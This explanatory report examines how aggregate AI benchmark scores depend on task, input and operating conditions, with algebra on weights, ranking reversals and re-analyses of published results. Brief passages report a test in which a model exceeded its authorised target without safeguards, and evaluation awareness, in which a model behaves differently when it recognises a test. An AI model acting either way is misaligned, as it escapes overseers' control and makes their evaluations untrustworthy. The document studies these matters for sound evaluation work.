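# When single scores mislead: how AI evaluation results depend on task and operating conditions

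## Aggregate scores and the conditions they average over

An aggregate score is one number that summarises how an artificial intelligence (AI) system performed across many test questions, tasks or conditions. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test material with a grading rule that researchers use to compare systems. Two systems with the same score can behave very differently, because many patterns of success and failure can produce the same average.

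### How a score is built

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or task. The model produces an output for each item, and a grader marks the output, in the simplest case with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% of them used exact matching for at least some items: a program compares the output with a stored answer. In 17.1% of the benchmarks a second language model acted as judge for some or all items. The evaluator then averages the marks. With n items and marks x₁ to xₙ,

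score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

so 83 correct answers out of 100 give a score of 83%.

A model's output can vary from one run to the next, so evaluators often run each item several times and have to decide how to combine the attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, while pass@k counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves an item half the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass@1 of 50% on that item and a pass@5 of about 97%. Safety tests likewise use an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which a grader judges that the system gave the harmful result.

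Some organisations combine several benchmarks into a composite index. The company Artificial Analysis describes the index behind its widely used model ranking in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up 25% of the total. Artificial Analysis chooses these weights and has changed them since version 4.3, which gave 30% each to agents and general ability and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning. The total also leaves out differences between categories. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has an index value of 26.0 but scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

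A composite index need not be a plain average. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the research organisation's Epoch Capabilities Index places models on one scale using results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A statistical procedure estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together from published results. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 is expected to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on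 ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 is expected to score 59% and 72%. These are expected scores, and a given model can do much better or worse on a particular benchmark than its index value implies.

Some evaluations end by comparing the score with a threshold. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), whose *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 100 critical studies, expect benchmarks to be of fundamental importance in classifying general-purpose models as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. A threshold reduces the score to a yes or a no, and the decision then lacks any information the averaging left out, unless the regulator asks for it separately.

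### Three families of conditions

A condition is any feature of the task, the input or the circumstances of use that can change how well or safely a system performs.

The first family of conditions consists of the task's kind, length and difficulty. An assistant that reliably summarises a one-page letter may miss clauses in an eighty-page contract. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *New Report*, which describes a statistical analysis of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The chemistry questions were harder for the models than those in physics and biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so an evaluator who sorts questions by human difficulty may not be sorting them by how hard they are for models. One score that accounts for task length is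 the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

A second set of conditions concerns the distribution of inputs, including their language, how rare a kind of case is, and which group of people a user belongs to. Voice control on a phone may work well for one regional accent and poorly for another. Some benchmarks fix one of these conditions. Artificial Analysis' index is primarily in English, and the company reports results in other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, separately. A buyer who needs a model for Swahili can't judge its performance in that language from the main index.

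The third family covers operating conditions. A chatbot may answer a question about yesterday's news correctly with web search on and wrongly with it off. Other conditions include the computing budget, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and the harness, which is the software around a model during a test (prompts, tools, memory management and scoring).

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, show how large these effects can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results in two harnesses and at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

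| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the reasoning effort setting changes the score by 45 percentage points, but more effort doesn't always raise it, since the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, the setting hardly matters. ARC Prize labels and publishes both sets of results because the first allows a comparison between providers and the second measures a model with the memory features its provider designed for it. These labels are easily lost when others report the scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9%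 with 7.8% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a large gain. But GPT-5.6 Sol also does better with other settings, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported two months earlier.

Safety scores also depend on operating conditions. In one test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI reported a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" and 0% for Astra. The 48% rate is little evidence of how often Sol would do this with the safeguards on.

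Another operating condition is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour may shift when the input contains cues of a test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that represent them in AI testing. Evaluators can search the output for remarks that show such recognition, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. The guidance also advises evaluators to record reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards and the company that served the model, because different providers may run the same model with materially different capabilities.

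### Weights, and the two meanings of frequency

Every average gives each condition a condition weight, which is the share of the average that the condition contributes. This weight can differ between the test and actual use. If 10 of 100 equally counted items are in Spanish, Spanish has a condition weight of 10% in the test, but its weight in use may be close to 100% for a clinic in Madrid. The difference is harmless if performance is the same in every condition. The average is also adequate if the test has the same weights as the intended use and the user cares only about the total. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes an attempt to match the two sets of weights through indexes for single professions, in which each capability counts according to how often it appears in real tasks of the field.

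Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can report a response curve, which shows how performance, or a permitted limit, varies with a condition. For example, the curve might plot accuracy against document length. The evaluator can then state an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which a claim about performance or safety holds.

Engineers have long drawn permitted limits in this way, often with frequency in hertz (cycles per second) on the horizontal axis. A limit on ground vibration, for example, may allow faster movement at 40 hertz than at 10. In discussions of AI tests, "frequency" more often means how often a kind of case occurs. Frequency in hertz is a condition, whereas the rate of occurrence is normally a condition weight. Rarity can act as both, since a rare language has a small weight in an average over all users, and a model may also perform worse in it because the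 training data contained little of it.

### Three other faults of scores

A score can mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with conditions, and the remedies differ.

Benchmark scores contain random error because a benchmark has a limited number of items and a model's output varies. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different draw of questions would have given a different result, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. If those tasks stand for a larger population, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) could be as much as 6 percentage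 points. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Adding items and runs makes an average more precise by reducing random error, but it doesn't reduce the average's dependence on conditions. NIST's analysis shows that evaluators can distinguish random error from dependence on conditions. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical statements are valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems than on the logic task, but their performance on the table problems varied more from question to question.

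Contamination means that test questions, or their answers, were in the training data. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test of GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. Breaking down the results by date revealed the contamination here, but the way to avoid it is to use new or secret questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme in which models have no access to the test data in advance.

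A test can also measure the wrong thing. A score's construct validity is the degree to which it supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. A correlation between rankings can't prove what a test measures, and Desai and colleagues treat theirs as a reason for closer scrutiny. If BBQ-accuracy does measure reasoning instead of bias, breaking the score down by language or user group would only show differences in reasoning.

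A score can measure the wrong ability and also depend on a particular condition. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs but had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, so its high score depended on a drain being present.

### The 2023 case against reporting only aggregates

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023) is an early general statement of the problem in AI. It argues that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the results that would let others find out.

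Burnell and colleagues' main example was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They pointed out that the same system would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces. They also noted that a simple average over BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives a task on understanding sports the same weight as one on causal reasoning, and that evaluators seldom explain why. Pooling results can even reverse the ranking of two systems, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

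The first proposal was disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group or condition, either alongside the aggregate score or in place of it. Benchmark designers must vary the important features systematically and label each item with them, because a large dataset split at random may contain too few of the cases that matter. Burnell and colleagues cited a breast cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall comparison might replace its radiologists, whereas the breakdown supports using the system alongside them.

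The second proposal was to release item-level results, meaning the output and mark for every item along with the item's labels. Other researchers could then examine conditions that the original evaluators had not considered. Burnell and colleagues cited an analysis published in 2018, before most work on large language models, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They named the team behind HELM, a large benchmark for language models, as an example of good practice, and Desai and colleagues have since released their own item-level data.

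Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that labelling items takes labour and expertise, that breakdowns of results take space, and that privacy sometimes prevents the release of data. Scores on small subgroups are also more prone to random error, and an evaluator who compares enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. They recommended using large and varied test sets, correcting statistically for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing features before the analysis. They also accepted that the right level of detail depends on the consequences of failure.

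Their examples show that a good average can coexist with a serious failure, but not how often this happens. Measuring that requires systematic re-analysis of published results. The recommendation is now close to official advice, and later reporting formats have made it more specific. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 accepts mean accuracy for headline comparisons, but calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and tells evaluators to retain full logs. It does not go as far as telling them to publish the logs, which outsiders would need to check a breakdown.

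## What the arithmetic of averages shows

Some elementary algebra shows when a person who relies on an average can safely ignore differences between conditions, and when those differences matter.

### The gap between test and use

An evaluator first divides the tasks into conditions, for example short tasks and long tasks. Let p_c be a system's performance in condition c, w_c the weight of that condition in the test, and v_c its weight in actual use. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The published score S and the performance in use D are then

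S = Σ w_c p_c

D = Σ v_c p_c

where Σ stands for the sum over all conditions. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap:

D − S = Σ (v_c − w_c) p_c

The gap is zero if the weights match, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if performance has the same value p in every condition, because the sum becomes p × (1 − 1) = 0. With three or more conditions, positive and negative terms can also cancel by coincidence, but a slightly different mix of tasks would make the gap nonzero again.

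With two conditions the formula shortens to

D − S = (v₁ − w₁)(p₁ − p₂)

so a gap requires a difference in weights as well as a difference in performance. Suppose that half of the total weight moves from short tasks to long ones. A system that scores 90% on short tasks and 88% on long ones loses 1 percentage point on average, while a system that scores 95% and 30% loses 32.5 points. For any number of conditions, the gap is at most the spread between the best and worst p_c, multiplied by the share of the weight that moves.

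The formula assumes that a system performs equally well in a given condition during the test and in use. If its performance in use is q_c instead of p_c, the gap has a second part:

D − S = Σ (v_c − w_c) p_c + Σ v_c (q_c − p_c)

Contamination and evaluation awareness can both produce this second part, and changing the weights doesn't remove it. The performance measure can be accuracy or an attack success rate, although a weighted average doesn't describe how repeated attempts change an attack success rate.

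### How a ranking reverses

The gap between scores on short and long tasks can differ from one system to another, so changing the weights in the average can reverse the systems' order. In this invented example, model A is better at short tasks and model B is better at long ones.

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks | Average with 80% short tasks | Average with 30% short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
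| A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 49.5% |
| B | 85% | 50% | 78% | 60.5% |

Model A leads model B by 4 points on a test in which 80% of the tasks are short. In an office where only 30% of the tasks are short, B leads by 11 points. Both averages are correct, and neither model's score on short tasks or on long tasks differs between the test and the office.

To find where the ranking changes, let s be the share of short tasks. A's average is 95s + 30(1 − s), or 30 + 65s, and B's is 85s + 50(1 − s), or 50 + 35s. The averages are equal when 30s = 20, or s = 2/3, where both are 73.3%. A leads if more than two thirds of the tasks are short, and B leads if fewer are.

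If A leads by a points on short tasks and B leads by b points on long ones, the averages cross when the share of short tasks, s, equals b / (a + b). Here that is 20 / (10 + 20), or 2/3. If A led by only 1 point on short tasks, the crossing point would rise to 20/21, and B would be the better choice unless more than about 95% of the tasks were short. A buyer who knows the crossing point can often decide without knowing the exact mix. For example, an office that estimates its share of short tasks at between 10% and 50% should choose B, because that whole range is below the crossing point.

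### Simpson's paradox and dominance

Simpson's paradox also involves a reversal, but it arises because the two systems face different mixes of tasks. Suppose A scores 90% on short tasks and 40% on long ones, while B scores 85% and 35%. A is 5 points better on both kinds of task. If A attempts 20 short and 80 long tasks, it completes 18 + 32 = 50 of them. If B attempts 80 short and 20 long tasks, it completes 68 + 7 = 75.

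B leads by 25 tasks because its easier mix gave it 30 more and A's better performance offset 5 of them. Applying the same weights to both systems corrects for the difference in mix, and A then leads by 5 points whatever the weights are. This correction doesn't settle the earlier example, where A and B already faced the same mix and the better choice depended on the buyer's tasks.

Simpson's paradox can't arise when models complete the same fixed benchmark and every result counts, because they all face the same mix of tasks. It can arise when scores are missing. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) analysed HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 academic subjects, but excluded one version of Google's Gemini because HELM had its results for only 5 subjects. An average over those 5 would not have been comparable with the other models' averages. Records from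 actual use carry a similar risk if people give their harder tasks to the system they trust more.

If both systems face the same mix, a system that is better in every condition can't have the lower average. Let a_c and b_c be the performance of A and B. With common weights, the difference between their scores is

S_A − S_B = Σ w_c (a_c − b_c)

If A is better than B in every condition, every bracket is positive. No weight is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive and A leads. If A is only at least as good as B in each condition, the two can tie but A can't lose. This relation is called dominance.

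If system B outscores system A in even one condition, a mix with enough weight on that condition gives B the higher average. Leaving aside sampling error within each condition, a ranking of two systems therefore holds for every possible mix only if the higher-ranked system does at least as well as the other in every condition.

Dominance also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks. In the Simpson example, A scored 40% on long tasks and B scored 35%. Suppose half of these tasks were legal and half were medical. Suppose also that A scored 60% on the legal tasks and 20% on the medical ones, while B scored 35% on both. A would still lead on long tasks overall, but a hospital whose long tasks are all medical would get better results from B.

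### Rankings over many tasks

In a benchmark with dozens of tasks, each task can count as a condition. One model can then dominate another only if it wins or ties on every task. When no model dominates, the ranking depends on the rule for combining the results.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which combine the models' scores, usually by averaging, from ordinal benchmarks, which use only the order of the models on each task. HELM, for example, is ordinal because it ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another, averaged over all opponents and tasks.

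Averages and win rates can disagree about the same results. If A scores 60% on each of three tasks and B scores 61%, 61% and 20%, A has the higher average (60% against 47.3%), but B wins two of the three tasks. Averaging assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every task. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with widely spread scores can then dominate the ranking, and that models earn more credit on tasks where improvement is easier. A win rate avoids this problem by ignoring the size of each difference, so B's 40-point loss counts no more than a 1-point win.

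The choice of rule also affects attempts to raise a ranking artificially. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats deliberately training on benchmark data as a way to manipulate the combined ranking. Every extra point on the leaked task helps the developer when scores are averaged, but under an ordinal rule extra points help only if they lift the model past a competitor.

#### Arrow's theorem

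The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Zhang and Hardt restate the demands for ordinal benchmarks:

- No single task decides every comparison regardless of the other tasks.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models take part.
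- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task results.

No ordinal benchmark can meet all four conditions. The mean win rate fails the third, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
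| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 tie, because each wins 10 of its 18 comparisons. Model 4 then loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins out of 27 and model 1 has 16, so the tie is broken although no task has changed its order of the first three models. (Zhang and Hardt's paper prints a figure equivalent to 17 wins for model 1, which gives the same order.)

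Such changes also occur with real results. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

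#### Rescaled averages

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover plain averages, in which the order of two models never depends on a third. But many evaluators rescale the scores before averaging them, so that a task with a narrow range counts as much as one with a wide range. If the models in the comparison determine the scale, a third model can change the order of the other two. In the following invented example, the evaluator gives the weakest model on each task 0 and the strongest 100.

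| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Rescaled average without M | Rescaled average with M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80% | 50% | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| K | 70% | 60% | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| L | 60% | 30% | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| M | 20% | 40% | – | 16.7 |

J and K have the same plain average, 65%. After rescaling, J leads K, but adding M to the comparison puts K ahead, even though M is worse than both on both tasks. M's low score stretches the range on task 1 from 20 points to 60, which shrinks J's 10-point lead there from 50 rescaled points to 17. Rescaling a task therefore changes its weight in the average. An evaluator can avoid this instability by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for instance at the score for random guessing and at 100%.

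#### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that some ranking can change, but not how much rankings change in practice. Zhang and Hardt studied this in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the tasks' rankings look random. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that a search could produce without changing the models' order on any task.

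For cardinal benchmarks, the search simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. For ordinal benchmarks, the search started with the top 20% of models and added some from the remaining 80%.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the share of model pairs that swapped places, and 0.77 when they used the largest move by any one model. Among ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The search swapped 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with a diversity of 0.82, and 12% on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks with a diversity of 0.13.

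If model A outscores model B on every task, no reweighting can put B ahead, so a cardinal benchmark whose tasks all rank the models the same way is perfectly stable. Between the extremes of full agreement and strong disagreement, the trade-off has been measured, not proved. The measurements also describe the worst case, since the search could cut the weight of some tasks to a hundredth of the weight of others or less. When Zhang and Hardt let no task lose more than half of its weight relative to the rest, the share of swapped pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%.

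Random weights produce less extreme results. *BenchScope* (2026) reports results for 10,000 random weightings of six benchmarks. A different model took first place in 38% of the trials when every weighting was equally likely, but in only 12% when the weights stayed close to equal.

#### When a coherent ranking exists

Comparing two models at a time, and choosing the one that does better on most tasks or metrics, keeps other models from affecting the result. But the results can form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

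Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless argue that Arrow's fourth demand is too strict for benchmarks, because metrics behave systematically and a rule needn't handle every conceivable combination of rankings. One sufficient condition is single-peakedness, which holds if the evaluator can line up the models so that each metric ranks one model first and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of metrics, majority comparisons then always give a ranking without cycles, and adding a model can't change the order of two others.

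Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with different combinations of three to six metrics. Majority comparisons gave a coherent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With three accuracy metrics the figure was 100%, which is unsurprising because these metrics differ mainly in how strictly they treat formatting. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics it was 80.84%. Most of the sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions for a coherent ranking less often. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a coherent ranking. When there is no coherent ranking, they recommend naming a model that beats all the others, if there is one, or publishing a shortlist.

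Evaluators can also choose not to rank models overall. Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, present a benchmark with 22 challenges and 95 subtasks. They encouraged the designers of each challenge to choose suitable metrics and don't name an overall winner. This avoids arbitrary weights, but anyone who has to choose one model must decide how to weight the challenges.

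### Tasks with several legitimate answers

A sentence can have many good translations, and an article can have many good headlines. If the grader accepts only an exact match with one stored answer, the score depends partly on which good answer the benchmark's designers stored. If a question has two equally good answers and the stored one was chosen at random, a model that gives either answer has a 50% chance of matching it. If half of a benchmark's questions are like this and the rest have only one good answer, a model that always gives a good answer can expect to score only 75%.

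Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, describes such tasks with a reliability ceiling, R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y). Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reference answer before anyone sees the question X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the question removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, where the question determines the answer, and lower for creative writing. Proposition 3 of the paper concerns a group of models and has these assumptions:

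- The items are independent draws from a task with R* below 1.
- The grader marks each output by exact match with one reference answer.
- The reference is a random draw from the legitimate answers, independent of the model's output.
- Every model has some chance of matching the reference on every item.

Under these assumptions, the correlation between the models' scores in two independent runs is strictly less than 1. The proof splits each score into the model's true average and random noise. If the true averages have variance σ²_μ across models and the noise has variance σ²_ε, the correlation is

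σ²_μ / (σ²_μ + σ²_ε)

When an item has several legitimate answers, a match is possible but not certain, so the noise variance is above zero and the correlation is below 1.

The proposition doesn't specify how far below 1 the correlation falls. The correlation rises with the number of items because the noise shrinks. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each match has a probability of about 50%, the correlation is 0.50 with 100 items, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000. Majumdar concludes that rankings on such tasks are unstable at practical benchmark sizes, but supporting that conclusion would require measurements that the proposition doesn't include.

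This kind of noise also occurs in tasks with only one correct answer when a model's output varies between runs. If a benchmark uses the same reference answers for every run, its scores may be similar each time but still depend on an arbitrary choice of references. Majumdar recommends accepting several reference answers per item, which addresses the arbitrary choice directly, while adding more items with one reference each only averages out its effect.

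### The size of the effects

The formulas assume that performance in each condition and the weights in use are known. The evaluator knows the test weights but has to measure these other two quantities. If an evaluator publishes a breakdown by condition but nobody knows the weights in use, readers can conclude only that performance in use lies between the scores in the worst and best conditions. For model A in the ranking example, that range is 30% to 95%.

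Theory also doesn't show how often real systems have crossing points near the mixes that users face. Zhang and Hardt's searches show how far a ranking can move under unfavourable changes, but such changes may be rare. *Position* (2026), which examines whether task-level results support claims that a model is the best available, calls the relationship between task variety and ranking stability an open question. It also warns that a low win rate can reflect either disagreement between tasks or weak performance, and that the overall figure alone can't distinguish the two.

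## Re-analyses of published benchmark results

The formulas for averages show how much differences between conditions could matter. To measure the actual differences, researchers can break down existing benchmark results by topic or question. This can only show the effects of conditions that vary within the benchmark. If every question uses the same prompt format and harness, the results don't show how the model performs with others.

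### Uneven results within one benchmark

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces HARMONY, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. A program finds the subdomains by grouping questions on which the model assigns similar probabilities to possible answers. On high-school questions from MMLU, these groups matched the actual subjects only partly (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but better than groups from the other methods tested.

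Suppose subdomain i contains a share w_i of the questions and the model's accuracy there is a_i. The average accuracy is μ = Σ w_i a_i. With k subdomains, the calculation then has three steps:

K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ) / b)²)

m_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

HARMONY = −(Σ m_i ln m_i) / ln k

K_i is 1 when the accuracy in subdomain i equals the average, and it falls towards 0 as the accuracy moves away from the average. The second line combines K_i with the size of the subdomain to give shares that add up to 1. The third line is the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of evenness, scaled so that equal shares give 1. The bandwidth b determines how quickly K_i falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02 (2 percentage points).

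The following invented models all average 70% on a benchmark with four subdomains.

| Model | Accuracy by subdomain | Share of questions | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 25% each | 1.00 |
| Q | 75%, 72%, 68%, 65% | 25% each | 0.95 |
| R | 90%, 78%, 62%, 50% | 25% each | 0.95 |
| S | 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 25% each | 0.79 |
| T | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.42 |

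For model S, three of the four accuracies equal the median of 80%, so the median distance is 0 and b takes its minimum of 0.02. The three strong subdomains are 10 points from the average, which gives K = e^−25, and the weak one is 30 points away, which gives K = e^−225. The second value is so much smaller that each strong subdomain receives about a third of the total and the weak one almost nothing. HARMONY is therefore ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79.

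Models Q and R have the same HARMONY, although the gap between the best and worst subdomain is 10 points for Q and 40 for R. The bandwidth grows with the spread of the accuracies, so HARMONY depends on the shape of their distribution and hardly on its width. Model T has the lowest HARMONY even though its accuracy is the same in every subdomain, because most of the questions belong to one subdomain. A low value is a reason to look at the accuracy in each subdomain, but it doesn't prove that the average misleads. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY next to accuracy and treat it as a complement to subdomain results.

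Evenness was calculated for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2. It varied widely between benchmarks. Larger models had more even results in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even results in the Qwen and Llama families, so a reader can't infer evenness from a model's size.

To test whether uneven benchmarks give fragile scores, Uzunoğlu and colleagues rebalanced a range of benchmarks by removing questions that closely resembled others. They removed as little as 5% of the questions from the most even benchmarks and up to 50% from the least even. Accuracy stayed about the same on the more even benchmarks, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short texts), but often changed by a statistically significant amount on less even ones, such as PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). The pattern was the same when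 they removed an equal share from every benchmark, and removing more than about 30% changed the scores little further. These changes are evidence that the removed questions differed in difficulty from the rest. The rebalanced score isn't necessarily the right one for a particular user, whose tasks may match neither version of the benchmark.

Across the Qwen3 models, HARMONY averaged 0.85 on MMLU's college biology questions and 0.75 on its college physics questions. In biology, with one exception, a model with a higher overall score also did at least as well in every subdomain. In physics, the model with 14 billion parameters beat the one with 4 billion overall (69.6% to 58.8%), but lost to it on special relativity (57.1% to 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%). The relativity scores match 4 and 5 correct answers out of 7, so that reversal may be due to a single question.

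### Losses beneath a net gain

A new version of a model can improve on average but get worse at some tasks. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured this for upgrades between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used 900 existing items: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following precise instructions). Each model answered every item 50 times with the same settings.

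Xu and Wu counted an item's success rate as having risen or fallen only if it changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. They checked the procedure by shuffling the model labels 1,000 times. In each comparison, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items that rose | Items that fell |
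|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
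| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both rises and falls. The first gain of 2.3 points, for example, combines 41 items that rose with 25 that fell. Across all nine, 9.4% of the results rose, 7.5% fell, 69.2% stayed practically the same and 13.9% were inconclusive.

These shares would probably be smaller on many other benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose tests that left the models room to change. They rejected GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, where the models answered most items either almost always or almost never correctly. The repetitions were also needed to identify the reliable falls. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per model at random, only 87 of the 202 reliable falls appeared as a change from correct to incorrect, and another 88 such changes occurred on items without a reliable fall.

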